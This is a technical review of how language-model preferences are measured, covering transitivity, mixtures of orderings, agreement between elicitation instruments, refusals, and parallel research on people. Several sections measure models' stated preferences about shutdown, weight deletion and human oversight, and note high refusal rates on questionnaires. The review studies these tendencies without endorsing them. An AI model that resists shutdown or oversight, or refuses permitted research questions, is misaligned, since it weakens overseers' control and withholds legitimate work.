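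| Task | Excess shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6–9.2 | 1.0–4.9 |
| Jokes | 1.1–5.8 | 1.0–3.5 |
| City populations | 0.02–6.3 | 1.0–4.9 |
| Half-lives | 1.9–7.7 | 1.0–4.5 |

Most of these departures are modest. They are statistically clear because each task contains 19,600 triples and the models answered every pair many times.

Holding the order fixed does not remove a position habit, though, and can make it produce cycles. Suppose a model prefers sorting to the limerick and the limerick to proofreading, by 0.6 in log-odds at each step, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's log-odds. The prompts always list proofreading first, and the limerick before sorting. Proofreading then beats the limerick 60% of the time, the limerick beats sorting 60% of the time, and sorting beats proofreading 55% of the time, so the choices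 form a cycle even though the model has one ranking and one position habit.

Pooling the two orders solves this problem if the habit is equally strong for every pair, because the pooled share still rises with the gap between two items. The pooled data also failed the test, but they combined four wordings, and the model might have ranked the items differently under each one. Testing each wording separately, with the two orders averaged, would rule out both explanations.

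### Three voters in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several consistent orderings. The idea comes from voting theory, where Condorcet's paradox shows that voters with consistent rankings can produce inconsistent majority preferences. The earlier example of a model that divides its calls equally among three rankings works the same way, with each ranking corresponding to one voter. The first voter ranks the tasks proofreading, limerick, sorting; the second ranks them limerick, sorting, proofreading; and the third ranks them sorting, proofreading, limerick.

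Whether the pooled choices form a cycle depends on how often the model uses each ranking.

| Choice | Voters in favour | Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% | Weights of 55%, 30% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread over limerick | First and third | 65% | 70% |
| Limerick over sort | First and second | 75% | 85% |
| Proofread over sort | First only | 40% | 55% |

The first set of weights produces a cycle. In the second set, the first voter has more than half the weight, so the pooled choices always match that voter's ranking and no cycle can occur. Strong transitivity still fails, because it requires proofreading to beat sorting at least 85% of the time, and the actual rate is 30 points lower.

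The researchers' mixture model follows the same logic but lets each voter make errors:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik))]

Here π_k is the weight of ordering k, θ_ik is the score of item i in that ordering, and α_k is the share of choices decided by a coin flip. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarised the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings share it equally.

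Extra orderings always help a model fit the data it has seen, so the researchers also tested predictions for new pairs. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and had little or no advantage on jokes and cities.

Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas fitted a single ordering of whom to spare, with children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. People's answers needed three orderings. The main one, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's, and another, with 26%, put lawful, high-status people above children and pregnant women. The older Gemma 3 12B had about two effective orderings, and neither matched these human orderings.

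### Other explanations for the same choices

The orderings aren't necessarily competing values, though Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Several orderings also appeared in the factual tasks, where values have no role. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 3rd of the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the dominant one. The researchers attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items. The choices alone can't show whether two orderings of moral dilemmas reflect two sets of values or the same sort of confusion.

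The different rankings may also come from the prompts. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four wordings, half of which asked the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian. If each wording produced its own ranking, the pooled answers would look like a mixture even if the model never switched rankings within a wording. Changing the question can change the ranking. Jee and Shaw found that asking which film to recommend to a general audience gave a ranking that correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings from questions about preference. Comparing the weights of the rankings between wordings would show how much of the mixture comes from the prompts.

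Correlated noise could also produce this pattern. In the example of the two letters, a call that makes letters more attractive raises the appeal of both, so the choice between them stays reliable while the choice between a letter and the limerick varies from call to call. A single ranking with such noise can violate strong transitivity, and the mixture model may represent it as several orderings.

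Noise can cause violations of strong transitivity even when it is uncorrelated. The researchers state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, but this holds only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose three outcomes have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and noise with standard deviations of 2, 0 and 0.5. The first beats the second 69% of the time, the second beats the third 98% of the time, and the first beats the third only 83% of the time. The strong-transitivity test therefore rejects a scale with equal noise, but not the scale in *Utility Engineering*, which the prediction test didn't include either.

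The number of orderings is uncertain too. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and two of the estimates were close to five. In eight of the 28 model-task pairs, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, yet strong transitivity still failed in every combination of wording and order. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B's half-life answers, with an excess shortfall of 7.7 points. A mixture of orderings can't explain those failures, but position habits or unequal noise could.

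### A direct test of the mixture

Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could explain five models' judgments of moral violations. These judgments contain no sampling noise. Each of the 60 choice sets contained one model's judgments on all 21 comparisons between seven moral principles, for one set of scenarios and one order of presentation.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked principle in every pair. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choice among seven options fit a single ranking. But only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, met the stricter standard of the model following one ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair.

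Only 13 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings. This counts against the mixture explanation, because any probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' model can generate would pass the test. However, even a small departure from a mixture fails it. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, a mixture requires it to pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picks A over C 95% of the time fails, even though it clearly ranks A first, B second and C third. Some of the sets that followed one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair failed in this way.

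Choices can pass either test and fail the other. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C in 60%, 60% and 40% of trials, its choices form a cycle but fit a mixture. Shares of 100%, 100% and 50% fit a weak ranking but no mixture. If every set of choices fits a mixture, their average must too, but averaging two sets that each fit a ranking can create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities, in the same order, are 90%, 60% and 90% in one set and 20%, 90% and 0% in the other. Each set fits a ranking, but their average of 55%, 75% and 45% forms a cycle.

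Counting transitive sets understates the effect of presentation order. Reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 accounted for three of the four stable cases and DeepSeek V3.2 for the other. In one set of scenarios, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least serious in the other. Both rankings were transitive, so a test for cycles would not have detected the inconsistency.

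### Why cycles can be rare when a single scale fails

Weak transitivity depends only on which option wins each pair, while strong transitivity also depends on the margins. A model with one dominant ordering and some minor ones will usually have a clear winner in each pair but margins that don't fit a single scale, like the voters with weights of 55%, 30% and 15%. Unequal or correlated noise has the same effect. So the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* are compatible with the failures of strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found. The two studies also tested different models, and the largest of Chawla and colleagues' models has only 35 billion parameters.

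The frequency of cycles also depends on whether one counts triples or choice sets. Wasson and colleagues list every triple that formed a cycle, only 39 of the 2,100 in their data (1.9%). But each choice set contains 35 triples, and a single cycle rules out a ranking of all seven principles, so those 39 cycles left 24 of the 60 sets without a consistent ranking. Similarly, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles.

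How much wrong margins matter depends on how the results are used. A researcher who only wants to know which of two outcomes a model usually chooses can tolerate them. Exchange rates between outcomes, however, depend on the distances between the fitted values, which depend on the assumed noise. A model can therefore have almost no cycles and still give unreliable exchange rates.

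## Do different ways of asking find the same preference?

Most of the experiments described so far used one method of eliciting preferences, usually a forced choice between two options. If a model consistently chooses to avoid being shut down, other methods should show the same preference, as long as the questions are equivalent. Similar methods usually do agree, but less similar ones can produce unrelated rankings of the same outcomes.

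### Pain in numbers and in words

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison that used a simple game. Nine models picked 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and were told to get as many points as possible. According to the prompt, picking 3 also brought a momentary feeling of pain, whose intensity varied from prompt to prompt. This type of instrument, an intensity ramp, measures the switch point, which is the intensity at which a model usually gives up the extra point.

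The researchers described the pain with a number from 1 to 10 in one version and with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in the other. They ran each prompt 50 times. GPT-4o had a clear switch point with numbers but not with words. Llama 3.1 405B gave up the points more often as the number rose, but kept taking them however the pain was described in words. Some models may have misread the words. Command R+, for example, avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, as if it were milder.

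In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with outcomes that could affect the model itself: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. They tested eight models on all six outcomes, for 48 combinations. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, but only five met their standard for a coherent preference, and 26 showed no trade-off.

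These counts probably understate how consistent the models are. A model counted as coherent only if its choice share moved in the same direction across all 11 intensity levels. With 50 answers per level, a model whose true share fell steadily from 75% to 25% would still show neighbouring levels in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and it would pass less than one time in twenty. A model that never changes its choice also fails, although always putting points first is a consistent preference. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice at every level of shutdown but gave up the points at the lowest level of deletion above zero.

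Mazeika and colleagues had found far more coherent preferences using forced choices. But the two studies used different models and outcomes as well as different ways of asking, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

Hung tested the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes and changed only the instrument used to elicit preferences. The outcomes were relevant to AI welfare, such as shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (its stored parameters), repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung ran each of the five instruments five times.

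| Instrument | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described states |
| Numerical ramp | Play the points game, with the outcome graded in numbers |
| Verbal ramp | Play the points game, with the outcome graded in words |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another |
| Self-prediction | Predict its own choice between two states |

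When Hung averaged the scores over the eight models, forced choice and self-prediction agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The numerical and verbal ramps also agreed well (0.86). But forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 15 outcomes. The true value of the 0.01 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but even 0.5 is far below the correlations between similar instruments.

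The negative correlation could come from a mistake. Hung scored every instrument so that a higher value means greater willingness to accept an outcome, and accidentally reversing one scale would produce a negative correlation. Hung checked for such errors before collecting the data but can't rule one out in the verbal ramp, because the published version had no wording for favourable outcomes and Hung had to write it. But correcting a reversal of the whole verbal ramp would also change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86, which would be strange for two versions of the same game. An error that affected only the favourable outcomes is more plausible. Neither kind of error would explain the correlation of 0.01 between forced choice and the numerical ramp.

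### Calculating generalisability

Generalisability theory, which dates from 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. The five instruments use different units, so Hung first standardised the scores for each combination of model and instrument. Hung then ran the analysis on the five models with complete data.

| Source of variation | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
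| Outcome | 0.1883 | Differences between outcomes that all models and instruments share |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | A model's own departures from that pattern, whatever the instrument |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | An instrument's departures, whatever the model |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | Departures specific to one model under one instrument |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | Differences between repeated measurements |

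Hung wanted to know how reliably the scores show what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. The signal is therefore the model × outcome variance. The last two rows are errors, which shrink as the researcher averages over more instruments and repeats. With i instruments and r repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.05, so only about a twentieth of the variation in the first set of scores would carry over if another researcher picked a different instrument and measured once. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is 0.0279/0.0803, or 0.35.

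With a single instrument, more repeats can raise the coefficient only to 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 12.4%, because they remove only the last term. The other 87.6% is the share of the variation between models that depends on the instrument, which is Hung's main result.

That share would be above zero even if all the instruments measured the same thing, because some estimate preferences less precisely than others. Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers to every instrument. The instrument share averaged 27.8%, was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations, and never exceeded 44.2%. The real figure is about twice that maximum. It stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes whose ramps varied something other than intensity, such as probability or delay.

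Standardising may have inflated the share somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so its standardised scores on that instrument depend on the remaining 4%. But the share stays above 78% when either Gemini or the exchange-rate instrument is removed. The formula also treats the five instruments as independent samples of all possible instruments, although forced choice and self-prediction are practically the same. Five distinct instruments might agree even less.

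### What a low coefficient means

The coefficient measures only how the models differ from one another, so a value of 0.05 doesn't mean that a model's ranking of the outcomes is almost entirely arbitrary. If every model put deletion last under every instrument, that agreement would not raise the coefficient. The five models had fairly similar preferences, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there was little difference between them to measure.

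The same variances can answer a different question: how well would a single model's own ranking carry over? The signal then includes the variation that all models share, and the errors include the instrument's effect on all models:

G = 0.2162 / (0.2162 + 0.5087/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

This gives 0.21 for one instrument and one repeat, and 0.65 for five instruments and five repeats. A single instrument is still unreliable. Five together measure a model's preferences reasonably well, but are much less informative about how it differs from other models.

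Reliability also depends on the outcome. For human oversight, the coefficient was 0.89 with five instruments and five repeats, but it would fall to 0.36 with one instrument and one repeat. At 0.89, the instruments largely agreed on which models were more willing to accept oversight, though this doesn't show whether any model favours it. Luck may also have contributed, because 0.89 is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on only five models.

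Criticism (0.77) and the properties of a successor model (0.75) came next, and 11 of the 15 outcomes were below 0.5. Four had a coefficient of zero: deletion of the weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories between conversations. Anthropic has already acted on two of these, by promising to preserve the weights of retired models and letting some Claude models end abusive conversations. A coefficient can be low for different reasons, so the zeros do not show that the models are indifferent. For deletion of the weights, the ranking of models by willingness to accept it varied greatly between instruments. For running as several parallel copies (0.26), the models hardly differed under any instrument.

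### Prices for one flight and for two

The welfare outcomes have no natural unit, so it is hard to say when two instruments should agree. Prices avoid this problem because the surcharge for swapping one flight for another should equal the difference between their maximum prices. Ford and colleagues tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms, using nine descriptions of a customer's tastes and 15 calls per question.

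For five of the six models, no single set of dollar values fitted the answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no single set fitted the answers for four of the nine. The typical error of the best fit was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

The researchers also compared questions of the same type. They asked directly for the surcharge between two offers and compared it with the sum of two other surcharges, one from the first offer to an intermediate offer and one from the intermediate offer to the second. The table gives the share of comparisons with a statistically significant discrepancy. About 5% would be significant by chance.

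| | Same type of question | Surcharge against single prices | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2% |

Every model's answers conflicted more often when the type of question changed. The last column shows how often single prices clearly favoured one offer while the surcharge clearly favoured the other, so an agent's purchase would depend on the question. Qwen looks the most consistent in this table, probably because its answers varied so much that fewer discrepancies reached statistical significance. It had the worst fit for hotels.

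Some of these discrepancies could have a reasonable explanation. Suppose a traveller has only $400 to spend, and both hotel rooms are worth more than that to them. Their maximum price is $400 for either room, which implies a surcharge of zero, even if they would pay $60 extra for the better one when both are cheap. Ford and colleagues' test assumes that no such budget limit applies. The surcharge question also lists both prices, unlike the single-price question, and a listed price may suggest something about quality.

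### From stated preferences to behaviour

Different ways of asking gave far more similar results in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models choose between pairs of donation recipients from a set of 72, and separately rank 36 of them in a single list. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

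The models' preferences also predicted which recipients they recommended, in separate conversations, to a user who wanted to donate. The correlation between recommendations and preferences was 0.94 to 0.98 when the models chose between two recipients and 0.80 to 0.91 when they divided $100,000 among all 36. The prompt for choosing between two recipients described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to express their own preferences.

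The models' preferences among recipients had a small and inconsistent effect on the quality of their work. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, and each correct answer supposedly helped the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient and one was less accurate, all by less than one percentage point. Two others showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight one. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in such a task did depend on who would receive the donation.

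*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes another experiment in which preferences also failed to work as incentives. The researchers found coherent preferences in every model they tested, then offered preferred outcomes as prizes in a competition. Wang and colleagues report that the prizes did not reliably improve performance. The paper on the experiment, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), covers a range of recent models but not the most advanced ones.

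*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models expressed in standard questionnaires with those implied by their moves in strategic games. In the questionnaires, the models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games. They gave almost no weight to inequality in either.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared three Claude models' stated preferences with their behaviour. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about. The model then explored four virtual rooms, each containing a different kind of letter: letters about its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. In one condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In another,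 entering the criticism room earned 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned 2. The table shows, on average, what share of the letters each model read were in its favourite room, where 25% would indicate no preference.

| | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

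When no coins were involved, two of the models behaved as they had said they would, but only Opus 4 clearly kept its preference once its favourite room became expensive. The averages are uncertain, because each comes from only ten sessions. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in nine, eight and six sessions in the three conditions, and these differences must be noise, because the coin rules appeared only after it had read four letters. The coin results are also hard to interpret, because the prompt gave the models no use for coins. Sonnet 4 sometimes did not understand that it could keep reading in a room after paying once.

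Wang and colleagues, who made 20 models do the tasks the models chose, also compared free behaviour with forced choices. They let the models write about anything, turned the texts into questions that would prompt similar ones, and mixed these with questions from real people. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on its free writing. This suggests that the two methods agree, but the preference may partly reflect how the questions were written, because a language model wrote the ones based on free writing and the models preferred well-written questions in general.

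Free behaviour depended on the tools the models had. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they could also search the web and run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 tended to read astronomy news.

In the forced choices, the models tended to choose the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their preferences among types of question were similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between models. But the models were all tested with the same method, so their agreement doesn't show that another method would find the same preferences. The models also had to do the work in every trial, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen differently if they didn't have to do it.

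### When a model refuses to answer

Some instruments get fewer usable answers than others. Across Hung's eight models, 92.3% of answers were usable with the verbal ramp but only 71.9% with the exchange-rate question. Every exchange rate that Claude Opus 4.8 gave was zero, so its rates did not distinguish between outcomes. The share of usable answers also varied by model. All eight had passed a preliminary test that required them to answer at least half of 50 questions, but in the main experiment Claude refused 18.4% of requests and gave usable answers to only 63.3%. Hermes 3, a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, gave usable answers to only 37.1%, mainly because many of its answers were malformed or too long.

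Researchers have handled refusals in several ways, and each can change the result. Hung left out Claude, Hermes and Llama 3.1 70B because the analysis requires a score in every cell. The 87.6% therefore describes five models that answered almost everything, and the instrument might matter more or less for the three that didn't. Tagliabue and Dung chose four models that would answer a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, because most of the commercial models they tested refused 80% to 100% of the time. Even those four models' scores shifted after irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as a request to add a flower emoji after every word.

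In a second version of Keeling and colleagues' game, picking 2 instead of 3 brought a stated amount of pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 39 of 50 calls when the pleasure was "intense" and in all 50 when it was "extremely intense". They counted a refusal as giving up the points, so these refusals look like a growing willingness to trade points for pleasure. But in one refusal, the model objected to endorsing addictive substances or behaviours, which suggests that it was avoiding the pleasure.

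Slama and colleagues repeated a refused request up to 100 times and, in most of their experiments, also made the model begin its answer with a statement of compliance. Repeating a request supplies missing answers but does not remove the bias that refusals cause. Suppose a model leans towards A in half of its calls and towards B in the rest, but refuses 20% of the time when it leans towards A and 80% of the time when it leans towards B. Out of 100 calls, it chooses A 40 times and B 10 times, and refuses 50 times. A makes up 80% of the answers, and repeating every refused call until the model answers will also give 80%. From the 100 calls alone, a researcher could say only that the true share of A is between 40% and 90%.

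When Slama and colleagues asked for donation advice without the opening statement, all five models refused more often for recipients they had ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. The models' preferences may influence their refusals. Or some recipients may be controversial, which could independently lower their ranking and cause refusals.

### What could reconcile the results

Slama and colleagues' high correlations are less surprising given how similar their questions were. Choosing between two recipients, ranking a list of them and advising a user where to donate all require a judgment about which recipient is better. Hung's forced choice and self-prediction are about as similar to each other, and they also agreed almost perfectly. The accuracy of a model's answers is a different kind of measure. A model can prefer one recipient and still work equally hard for all of them,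 especially if its training rewarded helpfulness, so weak effects on performance don't necessarily contradict its stated preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

The two studies also measured agreement differently. Slama and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single model, so it reflects any preferences the models share. If all five models favoured the same recipients, the correlations could be above 0.9 even if the methods disagreed completely about how the models differ. Hung's coefficient of 0.35 measures only agreement about those differences. The 0.65 for a model's own ranking is a fairer comparison, though the instruments it compares are much less alike than those Slama and colleagues used.

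Forced choices and intensity ramps may give different results because they measure different things. In a forced choice, the model chooses between two outcomes. On a ramp, it weighs an outcome against a goal set by the user, so the point where it switches also depends on how closely it follows instructions. A model that always maximises points because it was instructed to might still have clear preferences between the outcomes.

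The levels of two ramps also may not match. Suppose someone would rather have a headache for a day than lose their job. One ramp runs from one to ten hours of headache, and the other from a one to a ten in a million risk of losing the job. This person might give up a small prize to avoid three hours of headache but accept every level of the job risk to get the same prize. The ramps would then suggest that they mind the headache more, although their preferences are consistent. Excluding the four outcomes that varied something other than intensity barely changed Hung's result, but even the outcomes that varied intensity, such as criticism and restricted capabilities, have no common unit that would make "level 5" of one equal to "level 5" of the other.

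This explanation fits Ford and colleagues' results less well, because both of their questions use dollars and the arithmetic linking them is exact unless a budget or the listed prices interfere. The price experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a model's answers contradict each other. Hung's results show that one instrument can't replace another, but some of the disagreement may come from instruments measuring different things. Hung planned a behavioural task in which the options carried costs and rewards but did not build it, so the analysis compares only different kinds of questions.

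## How stable are the same inconsistencies in people?

Researchers have tested people for all the main kinds of inconsistency that they now test for in language models. People change their answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and they state prices that contradict their choices. Later experiments have confirmed all three findings. Adding a decoy shifts people's choices only with some kinds of options. Noise or changing preferences would explain much of the early evidence for cyclic preferences equally well.

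### Answering the same question again

In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes one participant who always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, the acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%.

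Many later experiments, including one by Hey and Orme in 1994, also found that people change their choices. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) analysed the choices of 155 people who went through 47 pairs of small gambles four times. Two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. If every change of answer came from a mistake, and all answers were equally likely to be wrong, people erred about 11% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Hey with similar gambles, answers from consecutive rounds matched 89.8% of the time.

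People were no more consistent when the questions came back in the same order. Spicer and colleagues had suspected that some of this noise came from shuffling the questions, because one question can influence the answer to the next.

Moral choices vary about as much. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time for the three easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time for the three hard pairs.

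These percentages measure how often people departed from their own majority answer, which can't exceed 50%, while the 19% for gambles measures how often two answers disagreed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers to a hard kidney question would disagree about 20% of the time, nearly the same rate as for gambles.

People changed their answers more often when the two patients were close in priority, based on the weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained. A single figure for how often people change their answers therefore means little unless we also know how hard the questions were, and the same applies to models.

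Some of the variation over longer periods probably occurs because some people's preferences change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), ran a similar experiment in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict choices between new patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions agreed. Independent errors would not produce this pattern. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Preferences can't drift over time across separate calls to an unchanged language model.

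### Framing

The best-known framing experiment is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem from 1981, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In that group, 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option.

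Large replications have found the framing effect, but it is usually smaller than in the original study. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 samples of participants and found an effect a little over half as large as the original on a standardised scale. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing found a small to moderate average effect.

Because each person in the disease experiment saw only one version, the results don't show how many people would have changed their choice if they had seen the other. If the two groups were alike, 50% of people might have switched from the certain option to the gamble and nobody the other way. Or 72% might have switched to the gamble and 22% to the certain option. Both would produce the same averages, but the second would make the effect on an individual much harder to predict. A model's average shift over many scenarios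 can also hide opposite shifts in some of them.

### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. According to Rath and colleagues, until then regularity was the only major axiom of choice that no experiment had contradicted. Many later experiments also found the effect, usually with options described by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating.

In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin, and separately Yang and Lynn, reported that the decoy effect often disappeared with pictures or other realistic descriptions. Huber and colleagues replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than the target (the option it is meant to help) and do not already strongly prefer one of the original options. They added that large differences in how people weigh the attributes can hide the effect, as can a strong like or dislike of the decoy. Rath and colleagues describe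 a later experiment with films that met all these conditions and still found no effect.

Rath and colleagues suggest that the decoy must also clearly lose to the target but not to the competitor when people compare them in pairs. An experiment can fail to meet this condition if, for example, it asks people to pick the largest of three rectangles. Suppose the target measures 10 by 5, the competitor 5 by 10 and the decoy 10 by 4. The decoy is wider than the competitor but shorter, so someone who compares widths and heights separately will see a trade-off between them. But someone who judges area will see that the decoy, at 40 square units, is smaller than both the target and the competitor, at 50 each.

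The researchers compared rectangles with star-like shapes. For the stars, people had to judge how much sand would complete each shape into a square. In pairwise tests, 61 participants recognised the decoy as worse more often when they compared it with the target than with the competitor, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles.

In a second experiment, 42 people chose among three stars. The target won 53.7% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, where 50% would mean no effect. Moving the decoy from one star to the other therefore shifted each star's share of those choices by about 7 points. With rectangles in the same triangular layout, there was no effect on average. This supports the proposed condition, but the stars were also less familiar than the rectangles, and the task was different. Because the star experiment always offered three options,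 it shows that choices violated independence of irrelevant alternatives but can't test regularity.

The same distinction applies to the nurses in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment. Candidates A and B each have nine years of total experience, and the decoy has seven. A recruiter who adds up the years will consider the decoy worse than both, while one who compares the skills separately will see that only A beats it on both skills. Before testing a model with a decoy, a researcher could check how the model chooses between the decoy and each of the other options. The hiring prompts also listed attributes as numbers, the format in which people show the effect most reliably. A model that reacts to a decoy described in numbers might not react to one presented in photographs or full product pages.

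### Cycles

In 1969, Tversky tested people with five gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. In present-day money, they ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in probability may choose the higher prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and last, so that their choices form a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

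In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed these data to test whether a mixture of rankings could explain each person's choices. Only one of the eight people departed significantly from such a mixture. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles and asking about each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets departed significantly from a mixture, and both came from the same person. Chance alone could produce that many at a 5% threshold.

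Regenwetter and colleagues also show why the number of cycles is a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. If choices perfectly follow a ranking of 102 options, reversing a single pair creates one cycle when the two options are two places apart, but 100 when they are the first and the last. The share of triples that form cycles, which researchers often report for language models, has the same weakness.

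In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated departures from a mixture, but many of those were probably large, so it may often miss small ones. Opposite cycles can also cancel out. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example in which a person's preferences form a cycle two thirds of the time.

| Share of the time | X or Y | Y or Z | X or Z |
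|---|---|---|---|
| One third (cycle) | X | Y | Z |
| One third (opposite cycle) | Y | Z | X |
| One third (ranking) | X | Y | X |
| Overall | X, 67% | Y, 67% | X, 67% |

The overall shares fit both the ranking X, Y, Z and a mixture of rankings, so neither test would detect the cycles. A language model could produce the same pattern if one wording led to a cycle and another led to the opposite cycle, which is another reason to test wordings separately.

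Preference cycles in opposite directions seem to occur in people. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used gambles designed so that the rule "choose whichever will probably pay more" leads to a cycle. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each amount equally likely. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. After correcting for errors, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of the preference patterns in the experiment were cycles in this direction and 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. Subtracting one percentage from the other would leave 7 points, although 29% of the patterns were cycles.

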